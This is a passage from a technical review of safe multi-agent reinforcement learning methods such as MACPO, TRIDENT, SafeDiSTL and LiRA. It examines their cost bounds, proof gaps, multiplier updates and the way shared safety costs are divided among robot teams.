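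Updating the robots in turn can still miss the best combination of actions. Suppose turning right together gives a reward of 2 and turning left together gives a reward of 1. If both robots already turn left, neither can gain by switching alone.

### From advantages to limits

Advantages describe the states that the old policies visit, while new policies lead to different states. MACPO therefore uses a surrogate, which averages the advantages of the new actions over the old states, and subtracts a penalty for moving too far. Each agent maximises

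surrogate reward − ν·D, with ν = 4γ·A_max/(1 − γ)²

D is the largest KL divergence between an agent's old and new action probabilities in any state. KL divergence measures how far apart two distributions are. A_max is the largest advantage of any joint action. An agent can always keep its old policy, which scores zero, so its best score is never negative. Adding the scores together shows that the team's reward can't fall.

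For costs, Gu and colleagues give this bound:

new Jᵢ ≤ old Jᵢ + Lᵢ + νᵢ·(D₁ + D₂ + … + Dₙ)

Lᵢ is a surrogate for agent i's cost that depends only on agent i's new policy. The other agents enter only through the size of their policy changes, so agent i's update doesn't require any other details of those changes. The factor νᵢ has the same form as ν but uses agent i's largest cost advantage.

One robot's update can raise the bounds for every robot, which leaves less room for later updates. Suppose two robots each have a limit of 10, their current costs are 8 and 9.5, and νᵢ is the same for both. Robot 1 updates first. Its change may add at most 0.5 to the bounds, because robot 2 is only 0.5 below its limit. Suppose it adds 0.3 to both bounds and raises its own surrogate cost by 1. Robot 1's bound is then 9.3 and robot 2's is 9.8. If robot 2's update leaves its own surrogate cost unchanged,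 it can add at most 0.2, which would bring the final bounds to 9.5 and 10.

A robot that uses up the room under its own limit leaves none for the robots that update after it, so they have to keep their old policies until the next round. Gu and colleagues draw a new random order each round so that the same robots don't always update last.

Their theorem states that reward never falls and every limit holds at every round. It assumes that the team starts within its limits, that the advantages are exact for every state and action, that D covers every state, including ones the robots rarely visit, and that the only action that directly affects an agent's cost is its own. The steps also have to be tiny, because with γ = 0.99, ν is 39,600 times the largest advantage.

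### A gap in the cost bound

Even under these assumptions, the cost bound doesn't always hold. Suppose robot 2 pushes a box into robot 1's path with probability p. If robot 2 does this, robot 1 incurs a cost of 1 at the next step whatever action it takes, and then the run ends. Robot 1's expected cost is γp. Its own actions don't affect this cost, so its cost advantages are all zero, which makes L₁ and ν₁ zero too. The bound then implies that robot 1's cost can't rise, but the cost doubles if robot 2 increases p from 0.1 to 0.2.

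The mistake is in how the proof adapts a known single-agent result. That result requires the cost advantage of the whole joint action, but the proof uses the advantage of agent i's own action, averaged over the other agents' old behavior. This leaves out the direct effect of the others' new actions on the next state, as in the red-light example.

The reward argument still holds because it uses the joint advantage. Splitting the cost advantage among the agents in the same way could repair the cost argument. Each agent would then have to estimate how its update affects every other agent's cost, so each agent in a team of n would need n cost estimates instead of one.

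### What the practical algorithm keeps

Nobody can compute exact advantages for a neural network in every state, so the practical version of MACPO estimates them from sampled runs. It also limits the average KL divergence over visited states instead of the maximum. It approximates reward and cost as linear in the network's parameters and the KL divergence as quadratic, which makes each agent's update a small problem with a known solution.

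The agent tries the resulting step and shortens it until the estimated reward improves and the estimated cost is within the limit. If the approximate problem gives an unsafe policy, the agent ignores reward and takes a recovery step in the direction that lowers its own cost.

The practical constraint drops the allowance for other agents' changes. In the box example, robot 2 would check only its own cost, and no recovery step by robot 1 could help. The steps are also much larger than the theorem permits. In most experiments, the average KL divergence could reach 0.0065. If the largest cost advantage is 1, or one unsafe time step, a change that large adds at least 257 to the bound, while most of the limits were between 0.2 and 5. Neither half of the guarantee therefore applies to the trained networks, though small steps and cost checks may still help in practice.

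Gu and colleagues also propose a simpler variant, MAPPO-Lagrangian. Agents still update in turn, but each has a Lagrange multiplier for its cost and maximises the reward advantage minus the multiplier times the cost advantage. The method replaces the KL limit with clipping, which removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than 20% in one update. It avoids the second-order calculations, which involve a matrix that grows with the square of the number of parameters.

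The published pseudocode resets each multiplier to zero at the start of every update. The multiplier would have little time to grow, since it takes only five steps of size 0.001 before the next reset. The experiments may have started it at 0.78 instead, because the settings include a "Lagrangian coefficient" of that value.

### Tests on divided robots

To test both methods, Gu and colleagues built Safe Multi-Agent MuJoCo, a set of tasks in a physics simulator. Each task divides one robot's joints among several agents. For example, two agents may each control three joints of a running robot called HalfCheetah. The policies were small networks with one hidden layer of 64 units. *Multi-Agent First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space*, by Zhao, Yang and colleagues, later used the same tasks with much looser limits, set at half the cost that ordinary methods incurred early in training.

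| Robot | Agents | Each unsafe step costs 1 | Limit, Gu and colleagues | Limit, Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ManyAgent Ant | 2, 3 or 6 | Within 1.8 m of a wall, or fallen over | 1 | 25 |
| Ant | 2 or 4 | Within 1.8 m of a wall, or fallen over | 0.2 | 50 |
| HalfCheetah | 2, 3 or 6 | Within 9 m of a moving obstacle | 5 | 30 |

In Gu and colleagues' tests, with five random seeds per method, both MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian brought the cost down to about zero on all these tasks. Three methods that ignore cost (IPPO, MAPPO and HAPPO) largely broke the limits. Safety reduced reward somewhat, and neither safe method earned more reward on any task than HAPPO, which also updates agents in turn. MAPPO-Lagrangian generally earned more than MACPO, and on the Ant tasks it also beat MAPPO. MACPO's cost fell more steadily than MAPPO-Lagrangian's, which was less stable early in training.

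These results are encouraging for the algorithms, but they don't test the theorem. The agents started with unsafe policies, which the theorem excludes. The cost also depends on where the robot's body is after each step, and every agent's joints help move it. The agents formally have separate limits but in effect share one cost that depends directly on all their actions.

Gu and colleagues also had two simulated arms insert a peg into a hole. Both methods reached almost zero cost, far below the limit of 30, so this result shows little about how the methods behave when the limit restricts the robots.

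Zhao and colleagues ran each method for 10 million samples per task. Both of Gu and colleagues' methods again met the limits, but MACPO's approximations often led to unsafe updates, and its recovery steps wasted samples. Its performance also got worse when six agents controlled the ManyAgent Ant. MAPPO-Lagrangian was so sensitive to its coefficient that Zhao and colleagues chose different settings for different types of task. On a second benchmark with simulated robot hands, MAPPO-Lagrangian took longer to become safe, and in one task a sudden drop in cost came with a large loss of reward.

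Their own method, MAFOCOPS, first works out the ideal new policy without worrying about whether a network can represent it:

new policy ∝ old policy × exp[(reward advantage − ν·cost advantage)/λ]

It then trains the network to imitate this policy. Here ν, unlike in MACPO, is a multiplier on the cost, and λ controls how strongly the policy favours the best actions. MAFOCOPS earned the best overall reward while meeting the limits, and it used less memory and computing time than MACPO.

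Zhao and colleagues attribute the difference in safety to "hard" constraints in MACPO and MAFOCOPS and a "soft" one in MAPPO-Lagrangian. But in practice they fix λ and raise ν when the cost exceeds the limit, which is the ordinary multiplier rule, so the results don't show that multipliers caused the difference. Both benchmarks gave each agent only one cost. In later tests, MACPO failed to keep a team within one shared limit.

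### Training without a central trainer

MACPO needs a central trainer to estimate the team's reward and pass each agent's update to the next. This may be impossible if the robots belong to different organisations or can communicate only with those nearby. *Decentralized Policy Gradient Descent Ascent for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) presents Safe Dec-PG, a method for such cases. Each agent keeps its rewards, costs and limit private and communicates only with its neighbours in a network, but every agent can still see the full state and all the actions.

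Each agent stores a copy of the whole team's policy parameters, and neighbours' copies must agree. In each round, an agent averages its copy with its neighbours' copies and takes a gradient step. It also keeps a running estimate of the team's gradient, because its own rewards and costs give only part of it. Finally, it adjusts its multiplier based on its own cost.

This handles the box example correctly. Robot 1's copy of the policy includes robot 2's parameters, so when robot 1's cost is too high, its gradient lowers the probability of pushing the box in that copy. Averaging passes the change on to robot 2, which doesn't need access to robot 1's cost or multiplier. But each robot has to store and train parameters for the whole team.

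Gu and colleagues object that agreement between neighbours amounts to sharing parameters, which could make the policies worse. But the neighbours agree on copies of the complete set of parameters, which includes separate parameters for each agent, so the agents can still behave differently.

Lu and colleagues prove that Safe Dec-PG finds an approximately stationary point, where small changes to the parameters or multipliers bring almost no improvement. The number of rounds grows as 1/ε⁴, where ε measures how far from stationary the result is allowed to be, so halving ε takes up to 16 times as many rounds. For neural networks, a stationary point may not be the best safe policy.

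### Local estimates of everyone's multipliers

In large networks, it's also impractical for every agent to see the full state. *Scalable Primal-Dual Actor-Critic Method for Safe Multi-Agent RL with General Utilities* (2023) restricts each agent to information from within a certain number of links. In *Distributed Primal-Dual Algorithm for Constrained Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning under Coupled Policies*, Dai, Wang and colleagues (2025) identify two weaknesses in that method: agents still need everyone's multipliers, and their policies don't take their neighbours' policies into account.

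In their own algorithm, DSPD, an agent's policy depends on the states and parameters of other agents up to κₚ links away, a limit they call the coupling distance. With κₚ = 1, an agent takes only its direct neighbours into account. Each agent estimates its gradient from states and actions within 2κₚ links, and from rewards and costs within κ + 2κₚ links, where κ is a second distance that the developer chooses.

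Agents exchange parameters and multipliers only with immediate neighbours, over a separate network that can change from round to round. They repeatedly average what they receive to estimate every other agent's parameters and multipliers, and use these estimates to act and train. No agent has to broadcast its multiplier, which Dai and colleagues present as a way to reduce the exposure of sensitive information. However, they also prove that the estimates converge to the true values, so every agent eventually learns every other agent's multiplier. They leave formal privacy protection to future work.

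Ignoring distant agents introduces only a limited error, because an agent's influence takes time to spread through the network and discounting shrinks effects that arrive late. Dai and colleagues prove that the error in the gradient is at most proportional to γᵐ, where m is (κ + 1)/κₚ rounded up. With γ = 0.9 and κ = 5, γᵐ is about 0.53 for a coupling distance κₚ of 1 and 0.81 for a distance of 3. A larger coupling distance lets agents coordinate more closely, but it also spreads influence faster.

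The constant in front of γᵐ is so large that, with the experiment's settings, the error bound is more than four times the largest value the gradient could have. The bound therefore shows how the error falls with distance, but not that the error is small.

The convergence result shows that, with high probability, at least one round out of a number proportional to 1/ε² produces a nearly stationary policy, up to the error from ignoring distant agents. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that such a policy may still break the constraints, and they leave a bound on violations to future work.

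They tested the algorithm on 25 simulated wireless transmitters in a five-by-five grid, with 16 access points between them. A packet arrives at each transmitter with probability 0.5 per step and expires after two steps. A transmission succeeds with probability 0.8 if no other transmitter uses the same access point, and always fails otherwise. Each success earns a reward of 1. Each transmitter's discounted number of transmissions must be at most 3.56, compared with 10 if it transmitted at every step.

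Dai and colleagues compared DSPD with the 2023 method and MAPPO-Lagrangian, using 16 random seeds. All three methods started over the limit. DSPD earned clearly more reward than the others, came down to the limit first and ended furthest below it.

But this is a poor test of joint safety. Any transmitter can stay within its own limit by transmitting less, whatever the others do, so the agents have to coordinate for reward but not for safety. Dai and colleagues also report the average cost across agents, so individual agents could exceed their limits even when the average does not. The grid is also too small to test scaling properly. With κ = κₚ = 1, each agent receives rewards and costs from agents up to three links away, which covers at least 16 of the 25 agents.

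### Multipliers that oscillate

Multipliers can allow unsafe behaviour during training even if they eventually settle, as the circuit example showed. Meng, Li and colleagues (2026) raise this objection in *TRIDENT* for robots that learn on real hardware, where an unsafe action can drain a battery or nearly cause a mid-air collision. They cite earlier work for the claim that multipliers oscillate. They did not measure the oscillation themselves.

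Alatur, Ramponi and colleagues raise a more basic problem, the duality gap that can arise with several agents. They conclude that this gap makes primal-dual methods inapplicable and potentially unsafe for a class of problems that includes teams with a shared reward. Their alternative solves a separate constrained problem for each agent, then makes the change that improves the team most. It provably reaches a point where no agent can do better alone, and it explores safely on the way. But the proof covers only problems with a fixed length and small, finite sets of states and actions.

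TRIDENT replaces the multiplier with a condition based on a Lyapunov function, which engineers use to prove that a system settles down. Here the function L(s) is the expected future cost from state s plus a small margin. With d for the limit and s′ for the next state, the condition is:

E[L(s′)] ≤ L(s) − α·(L(s) − d)

With d = 5 and α = 0.1, if L is 10 now, its expected value at the next step must be at most 9.5. The excess over the limit therefore shrinks by at least a tenth per step on average. If L is below 5, it may rise on average by at most a tenth of the gap to 5.

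The agents don't train on this condition directly. They update in turn, using a linear approximation to the cost constraint that is very close to MACPO's and doesn't contain α. Usefully, every agent also checks how its update affects every cost, which MACPO does not do. If a cost is already over its limit, a recovery step moves the policy to reduce it. Meng and colleagues present this step as an improvement on MACPO, which they say repeats its previous policy when it finds no safe update. However, MACPO has a recovery step too.

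Their theorem bounds the total violation over K rounds of training by a multiple of √K, so training for 100 times as many rounds could produce ten times as much total violation. The average violation falls as training continues, but any single round can still exceed the limit. This guarantee is weaker than safety in every round, which Meng and colleagues set out to achieve, and zero-violation training, which some work on safety certificates aims for.

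The proof also misapplies the Lyapunov condition, which compares successive steps of one run, by treating it as a comparison of successive rounds of training. TRIDENT trains discrete choices, such as which server a drone should use, through a smooth approximation whose error shrinks as a "temperature" setting falls. The proof lets the temperature fall to zero, but the algorithm stops lowering it at 0.1, after about 4,600 rounds. Meng and colleagues themselves argue, in their analysis of other methods, that an error that never disappears can make the total violation grow in proportion to K. They add a correction that should make the error proportional to the square of the temperature, but the algebra in their proof leaves a term proportional to the temperature itself.

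The experiments are more persuasive. In one, four simulated drones relay computing tasks from 20 users on the ground, within limits on energy use and area coverage. In another, eight vehicles cross a junction without traffic lights. The baselines include MADAC, a method from *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Convergence to Generalized Nash Equilibrium* (2024) that uses learned estimates of both reward and cost. The results are means over ten seeds.

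| Method | Drones: energy violations | Drones: coverage violations | Drones: reward | Junction: collisions in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO-Lagrangian | 5.8% | 4.2% | −5.82 | 2.6 |
| MACPO | 3.1% | 2.8% | −5.61 | 2.1 |
| MADAC | 3.4% | 2.9% | −5.46 | 1.8 |
| TRIDENT | 0.8% | 0.6% | −4.68 | 0.0 |

Meng and colleagues report 76.3% fewer violations than MACPO, a figure they get by adding the two percentages for the drones. They also report 13.5% more reward than the strongest method without constraints, but that is the gain over MADDPG, a weaker method. The gain over FACMAC, the strongest, is 7.7%.

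TRIDENT had advantages unrelated to its safety constraint. It received a formula for the drones' transmission delays and energy use, which the other methods had to learn from experience. Methods that couldn't combine discrete and continuous choices also ran in adapted versions.

A test that changed one part of TRIDENT at a time gives better evidence about multipliers. Replacing the Lyapunov-based update with an ordinary multiplier raised the combined violations from 1.4 to 8.3 and barely changed the reward, from −4.68 to −4.74. This supports the practical objection to multipliers, but it doesn't show that oscillation was the cause, because Meng and colleagues don't report how the multiplier changed during training and didn't try damping it. Removing the trust region raised the combined violations to 7.5, and removing the recovery step raised them to 3.9.

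At the junction, a method with a hand-designed shield that blocks unsafe actions also had no collisions in training. Its reward was 39.8, compared with 47.8 for TRIDENT. In a test with larger drone fleets, TRIDENT's total violations rose from 1.4 with four drones to 12.4 with 32, while MACPO's rose from 5.9 to 58.3. All these tests took place in simulators, and Meng and colleagues warn that real hardware would need wider safety margins than their bounds provide.

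## Robot teams with one shared limit: dividing the cost among agents

In the previous section, each robot had its own cost and its own limit. But some requirements apply to the whole team. For example, a load that several robots carry together must not hit anything. In *Safe Entropic Agents under Team Constraints*, Aydeniz, Marchesini and colleagues (2025) observe that existing multi-agent methods set limits for individual agents and overlook how safety depends on the team.

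A shared cost measures how badly the team did but doesn't identify which robot should change its behaviour. *SafeDiSTL* (Zheng, Singh and Mangharam, 2026) gives the example of three warehouse robots moving one large load towards an obstacle. To get past it, one robot has to push sideways while the other two keep pushing forward. If training penalises all three equally for a collision, they can end up deadlocked in front of the obstacle, where the load is safe but never reaches its destination.

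Credit assignment is the task of working out how much each agent contributed to a shared result. Most of the methods that Zheng and colleagues review apply it to rewards, while their own method, SafeDiSTL, applies it to a shared cost.

Equal penalties are correct on average. If one robot's push has no effect on whether the load hits the obstacle, then over many runs it receives the same average penalty whether it pushes or not, so the penalty doesn't change its policy. In a small batch of runs, however, the push can look harmful by chance. Also, before any robot has learned to steer, pushing less does prevent collisions, so training can settle on having the robots stop. SafeDiSTL puts most of the penalty on the robots with the most influence, so that they change course while the others carry on.

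### A safety score for a whole run

Zheng and colleagues write the safety requirement in signal temporal logic (STL), a formal language for statements about quantities that change over time. A formula combines comparisons, such as "the clearance is at least 2 cm", with operators such as "and", "always", "eventually" and "until".

Training needs a measure of how far a run satisfies or violates a formula, not just whether it satisfies it. *Efficient Robust Monitoring for STL* (Donzé, Ferrère and Maler, 2013) describes such a measure, called robustness. The score for each comparison is the margin by which it holds or fails. "And" and "always" take the smallest of the scores they combine, while "or" and "eventually" take the largest. The run satisfies the formula if the final score is positive and violates it if the score is negative.

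Suppose the clearance is 30, 12 and 5 cm at three successive moments and must always be at least 2 cm. The margins are 28, 10 and 3 cm, so the robustness is 3 cm. Donzé and colleagues prove that any run whose clearance differs from this run's by less than 3 cm at every moment also satisfies the formula.

SafeDiSTL uses formulas that require several conditions to hold at all times. The robustness is then the smallest margin of any condition at any moment. If it is negative, its size is the cost of the run, so the cost equals the worst violation. Otherwise, the cost is zero.

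### Counting only new peaks

Reinforcement learning works best with a cost for each step, and a worst violation isn't a sum over steps. SafeDiSTL turns it into one by charging only for violations that exceed the worst so far:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violation | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 2.3 |
| Worst so far | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | |
| Rise (the cost charged) | 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |

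The rises add up to 0.8, the worst violation. SafeDiSTL doesn't discount them, so a late violation counts as much as an early one.

The idea comes from *State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which presents a method for keeping a single robot within a limit at every step. A separate constraint for each step soon makes the problem intractable, but a single constraint on the sum of the rises in the worst violation so far has the same form as an ordinary cost limit. The cost of a violation then depends on what happened earlier, so the method adds the worst violation so far to the state. SafeDiSTL gives this number to the networks that predict future costs during training, but not to the robots' policies.

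The drawback is that after one bad violation, later violations that are no worse add nothing to the cost. In the example, the load could scrape along the obstacle at a depth of 0.8 for the rest of the run, and the cost would not rise.

### Dividing each rise among the robots

At each step, SafeDiSTL measures how strongly a small change in each robot's action would affect the robustness of the whole run. It does this by differentiating the score backwards through the simulator. The size of the resulting gradient is the robot's sensitivity, zᵢ. For a team of N robots, the rise at that step is then divided as follows:

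allocated cost of robot i = N × rise × zᵢ / (z₁ + z₂ + … + z_N)

If three robots have sensitivities of 3, 1 and 0, their shares are 75%, 25% and 0%. For the rise of 0.6 in the table, their allocated costs are then 1.35, 0.45 and 0. The factor N keeps the mean at 0.6. If every sensitivity is zero, the robots share the cost equally.

The exact score can't provide useful sensitivities, because it depends on only one condition at one moment. *Backpropagation through Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2020) warns that many of its gradients may be zero. SafeDiSTL therefore differentiates a smooth version of the minimum:

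smooth score = −(1/β) · ln(sum of exp(−β × margin) over all conditions and moments)

With margins of −0.8 and −0.7 and β = 10, the smooth score is about −0.83. The worse moment gets 73% of the gradient and the other gets 27%, whereas the true minimum would give the worse moment all of it. A larger β brings the smooth score closer to the true minimum. According to *STLCG++* (2025), developers commonly change β during training so that the approximation becomes more accurate towards the end.

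The smooth score is never higher than the true one, and *A Smooth Robustness Measure of Signal Temporal Logic for Symbolic Control* (2020) gives ln(m)/β as the largest possible difference for m margins. A run of 500 steps with three obstacles has 1,500 margins, so if β were 100, the smooth score could be 7 cm too low, which is a large error when the required clearance is 2 cm. SafeDiSTL avoids this problem by computing the cost from the exact score and using the smooth score only to set the shares.

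The allocation can still assign cost to the wrong robot. Suppose robot 1 shoves the load towards the obstacle and then loses contact with the load. One step later, while only robot 2 is touching it, the load hits the obstacle. Robot 1 has no influence at that step, so robot 2 receives the whole cost. Training evaluates a robot's actions using the later costs allocated to that robot, so robot 1 isn't penalized for the shove. A robot could also reduce its own cost by letting go of the load, which shifts the cost to its teammates without lowering the total. Equal penalties avoid both problems. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that preserving the total cost doesn't make the policy gradient an unbiased estimate of the shared cost's gradient.

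### One cost for the policies, another for the multiplier

Each robot's policy trains on the team's reward advantage minus λ times the robot's own allocated-cost advantage, but the multiplier λ responds to the true shared cost, averaged over complete runs. If λ responded to the cost allocated to a robot with no influence, it could fall to zero while the team kept crashing. Limits on individual robots have their own multipliers, so dividing the team's cost can't cancel them.

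The update for λ divides the excess cost by the limit d, so d must be positive. Training therefore allows a small average violation, although a run counts as safe in the experiments only if it has no violations.

*Two-Player Games for Efficient Non-Convex Constrained Optimization* (Cotter, Jiang and Sridharan, 2018) had already proposed a more general version of this separation. It addresses constraints based on counts, such as a rule that a classifier must give at least 80% of its positive predictions to a minority group. A tiny change in the parameters usually leaves such a count unchanged, so its gradient is almost always zero. The usual remedy is to replace the count with a smooth surrogate, but the trained model then satisfies the surrogate instead of the rule.

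Cotter and colleagues noticed that only the parameter update needs a gradient. The multiplier update needs only the constraint's value, so it can use the original count. They call the surrogate a proxy constraint and the resulting pair of functions the proxy-Lagrangian. With g₀ for the loss, g for the true constraint and g̃ for a smooth function that is never smaller than g, the two players have different goals:

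the parameters minimise λ₁·g₀ + λ₂·g̃

the weights maximise λ₂·g

The weights λ₁ and λ₂ are non-negative and add up to 1. Further constraints would each add a weight.

Their theorem depends on how well each player does over the whole of training. The parameter player's average result must be within ε₁ of what the best single choice of parameters would have achieved. The weight player's must be within ε₂ of what it could have achieved with the best fixed rule for moving weight between the terms. If so, a certain mixture of the models produced during training satisfies two bounds, where λ̄₁ is the average weight on the loss:

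average violation of the true constraint ≤ ε₂/λ̄₁

average loss ≤ best loss under the proxy constraint + (ε₁ + ε₂)/λ̄₁

The safety bound therefore applies to the true constraint, but the performance bound compares the result only with models that satisfy the stricter proxy. The true constraint allows more models, so the result may be better than the performance bound implies.

The theorem requires a mixture because there may be no single model for training to converge to, as in the earlier cosine example. Cotter and colleagues prove that a mixture of at most m + 1 models is enough for a problem with m constraints, and they give a linear programme for choosing a small mixture from the models produced during training.

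However, a mixture satisfies the constraint only on average. That may be enough for a classifier to meet a legal quota, even if it approves too few people from one group half the time and too many the other half. It is harder to defend for a robot team that alternates between a careful policy and a reckless one, because the team can exceed the safety limit whenever it uses the reckless policy.

In one test, Cotter and colleagues trained classifiers to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Among people who did earn that much, each of four groups had to receive positive predictions at no less than 95% of the overall rate. Without constraints, the error was 14.2%, and Black high earners received positive predictions at 81.6% of the overall rate. Using the surrogate for both players raised that figure to 111%, well above the requirement, but increased the error to 15.5%. Using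 the true constraint to set the weights kept the error at 14.2%. The figure for Black high earners was then 95.0% on the training data and 94.9% on the test data, just below the limit.

In tests on seven datasets, Cotter, Jiang and colleagues (2018, *Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints*) found that using the true constraint for the multiplier generally solved the training problem better, but they called the evidence for better solutions in practice inconclusive. The best single model from training often did as well as a mixture, and an ordinary multiplier update often did as well as the more complicated one in the theorem.

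This is encouraging for SafeDiSTL, which uses a single set of policies and an ordinary multiplier update, but the theorem doesn't cover it. The theorem requires a proxy that is never smaller than the true constraint, and SafeDiSTL allocates zero cost to a robot with no influence even when the team's cost is 0.6.

### Tests on transport, navigation and traffic

Zheng and colleagues compared SafeDiSTL with MACPO, MAPPO-Lagrangian and MAPPO, which ignores cost. They trained each method with six random seeds on three simulated tasks:

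- **Transport:** Three robots push a package 50 times as heavy as each of them around one, two or three obstacles. A run is a safe success if the package reaches its goal and always stays at least 2 cm from the obstacles.
- **Navigation:** Four robots pass through gaps in two barriers to a shared destination. They must stay connected throughout by radio links of at most 3.325 m, although messages can pass through other robots.
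- **Traffic:** Six districts control how many vehicles enter a shared city centre, which becomes congested if it holds more than about 8,786. The reward is the number of completed trips.

Training lasted 15 million simulated steps for transport and navigation, and 20 million for traffic. The first four columns of results show the share of test runs that succeeded safely. The last two columns are relative to MAPPO.

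| Method | Transport, 1 obstacle | Transport, 2 obstacles | Transport, 3 obstacles | Navigation | Traffic: trips | Traffic: time over limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO | 8.8% | 2.5% | 1.0% | 0.8% | 100% | 100% |
| MACPO | 0% | 0% | 0% | 4.4% | 47.6% | 0% |
| MAPPO-Lagrangian | 7.0% | 4.5% | 2.2% | 32.8% | 42.5% | 0.9% |
| SafeDiSTL | 35.6% | 16.2% | 3.5% | 43.9% | 71.4% | 0.3% |

With one obstacle, SafeDiSTL had five times as many safe successes as MAPPO-Lagrangian and four times as many as the best alternative, MAPPO, which had no safety training. Nearly two-thirds of SafeDiSTL's runs still failed.

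With three obstacles, the difference between 3.5% and 2.2% is too small to mean much, because SafeDiSTL's results had a standard deviation of 2.3 percentage points across seeds. SafeDiSTL also kept its clearance in fewer runs than MAPPO-Lagrangian (17.4% against 21.2%) and reached the goal in fewer (13.1% against 17.1%).

In navigation, SafeDiSTL's advantage came from reaching the destination more often, in 71.9% of runs against 53.0% for MAPPO-Lagrangian. The robots stayed connected about equally often, in 54.7% of runs with SafeDiSTL and 56.6% with MAPPO-Lagrangian. Zheng and colleagues suggest that grouping in the narrow passages also prevented collisions that would have slowed the robots. In traffic, SafeDiSTL completed 50% more trips than MACPO and 68% more than MAPPO-Lagrangian, and all three almost eliminated the time over the limit.

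The baselines may have performed worse than they could have. In transport, MACPO never delivered the package, yet it broke the clearance rule in more than 90% of runs. An overcautious team would have left the package alone, so MACPO probably failed to train properly. MAPPO-Lagrangian followed its published pseudocode, which repeatedly resets the multipliers. Both baselines also used a cost for every unsafe step and a separate network for each robot, whereas SafeDiSTL used the running maximum and one network for all the robots. The comparison therefore can't show how much the allocation contributed.

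### How much the allocation contributes

To find out, Zheng and colleagues replaced SafeDiSTL's allocation with equal shares, first with the same running-maximum cost and then with a cost at every step. They used the same seeds and test conditions. The transport results here are for one obstacle.

| Measure | Equal shares, cost at every step | Equal shares, running maximum | SafeDiSTL |
|---|---|---|---|
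| Transport: reached goal | 0% | 0.5% | 42.2% |
| Transport: no violation | 57.7% | 74.4% | 82.0% |
| Transport: safe success | 0% | 0.2% | 35.6% |
| Navigation: reached goal | 12.6% | 54.3% | 71.9% |
| Navigation: no violation | 90.4% | 2.6% | 54.7% |
| Navigation: safe success | 12.0% | 2.6% | 43.9% |
| Traffic: trips relative to MAPPO | 38.8% | 78.6% | 71.4% |
| Traffic: time over limit relative to MAPPO | 0.004% | 0.5% | 0.3% |

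The transport results are consistent with the earlier explanation of why robots get stuck. With equal shares and the running maximum, the team usually avoided the obstacle but almost never delivered the package. Allocation made deliveries possible and slightly improved safety. With three obstacles, however, allocation made the team much less safe. The team kept the package clear of the obstacles in 17.4% of runs with SafeDiSTL, compared with 62.2% with equal shares, although with equal shares it never delivered the package.

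In navigation, allocation greatly improved safety as well as progress. This may be partly because it strengthens the penalty for the robots responsible for the cost. If two of the four robots determine the longest radio link and split the cost evenly, each receives half of it, rather than the quarter it would receive if all four shared it equally. Zheng and colleagues did not test whether a stronger penalty shared equally by all the robots would have the same effect.

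Allocation didn't help in traffic. Equal shares with the running maximum completed 10% more trips than SafeDiSTL and spent only slightly longer over the limit. One possible reason is that a vehicle takes up the same space in the centre whichever district it comes from, so there is less to gain from treating the districts differently. The cost formula mattered more, since switching from a cost at every step to the running maximum doubled the number of trips.

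The multiplier's update rule also had a large effect. Zheng and colleagues repeated the equal-share tests with Adam, a common optimiser that adapts its step sizes. With the running maximum, Adam raised safe success in transport from 0.2% to 5.6%, but in traffic the team spent as much time over the limit as unconstrained MAPPO. They did not test allocation with a cost at every step, so it is unclear whether allocation needs the running maximum to work.

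### What the sensitivities require

SafeDiSTL needs a simulator that can provide gradients. This is difficult when objects make and break contact, so Zheng and colleagues used smoothed contact forces. They note that a developer could instead estimate the gradients by changing an action slightly and rerunning the simulation. But a transport run has three robots, two numbers per action and 500 steps, so changing one number at a time would take 3,000 reruns. Even if each rerun started at the changed action, the reruns would add about 1,500 simulated steps for every original step.

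A sensitivity also measures only the size of a robot's influence, not its direction. A robot that pulls the load away from the obstacle can have as much influence as one that pushes it closer, and both would then receive the same share of the cost. Each robot still has to learn by trial and error which way to change its behaviour. The simulator's gradient includes the direction, but SafeDiSTL discards it, and Zheng and colleagues leave its use to future work.

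The shares also depend on the units of each robot's actions. Suppose two robots have sensitivities of 3 and 1. If a developer rescales the first robot's commands so that one unit has a third of the effect, its sensitivity falls to 1 and its share drops from 75% to 50%, although nothing physical has changed. This matters most for teams that combine different kinds of robot. Zheng and colleagues have so far tested the method only in fairly simple simulations, not on real robots.

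### Shares based on what each agent gives up

A penalty can also be divided on a basis other than influence. *Who Bears the Burden?* (Cao, Fu and colleagues, 2026) considers two delivery robots that meet at a narrow corridor. One carries an urgent package and the other is on its way to collect one. Either could prevent a collision by waiting, but the team loses less if the empty robot waits.

LiRA learns how to divide the penalty among the agents to maximise the sum of their rewards. A single multiplier responds to the total cost. To adjust the shares, LiRA makes several copies of the current training state, trains each for a few more updates and estimates how the shares affected the total reward. It then discards the copies and continues the real training with the new shares. The procedure doesn't require gradients from the simulator.

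Unequal shares don't always help. In the circuit example from the first section, equal shares give both machines the same penalty per unit drawn, and they reach the best safe total reward of −2. If the first machine bears three-quarters of the penalty, both machines draw 1.5 and the total reward falls to −2.5. More generally, in a convex problem where no agent affects another's reward, equal shares are best once training has converged. Unequal shares can help if agents affect each other's rewards or if training stops early.

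The second reason may explain one of LiRA's main results. Cao and colleagues trained controllers for three buildings with a shared limit on excess electricity use. LiRA raised the total comfort score to −14,510, from −16,870 with equal shares, and kept average excess use within the limit (28.73 kWh against 28.76). In one run they examined closely, LiRA gave the largest shares to two buildings that were too cold, and these buildings then cooled less and became more comfortable. But they would have benefited from less cooling even without a penalty, so the shares seem to have partly made up for controllers that had not fully learned their own task.

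The result also depended heavily on LiRA's settings. Cao and colleagues tried six variations, each changing one setting. The average excess went over the limit in all six, and three variations gave less comfort than equal shares. Each average came from only three seeds, and results varied widely between seeds.

In a driving task with four cars, run with six seeds, the limit was 1 safety event per 1,000 steps. LiRA averaged 0.89 and equal shares averaged 1.02. LiRA also earned more reward, though both measures again varied widely between seeds. In an inventory task with 400 agents, both methods exceeded one of the two limits, LiRA by about 5% and equal shares by about 6%.

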